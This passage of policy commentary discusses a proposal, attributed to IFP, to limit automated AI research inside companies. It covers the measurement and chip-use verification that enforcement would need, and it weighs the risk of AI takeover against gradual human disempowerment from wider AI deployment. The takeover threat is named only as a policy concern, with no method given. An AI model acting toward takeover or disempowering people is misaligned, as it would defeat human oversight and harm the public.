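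The proposal depends on the measurements that are now missing. A government can't enforce a limit on automated research if it doesn't know how much of a company's research AI does or what its chips are used for. Companies could also relabel research as product development. IFP acknowledges that limits on American companies alone might help Chinese rivals, and it recommends developing technology that would let each country verify how the other uses its chips.

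Wider use of AI also carries risk. If more chips go to customers, more firms can replace workers and come to depend on AI they can't check. This shift would reduce the takeover threat but could speed up gradual disempowerment. That is probably a good trade for a society that has years to respond to changes in work and only months to respond to changes inside an AI company, provided someone also measures the changes in work.
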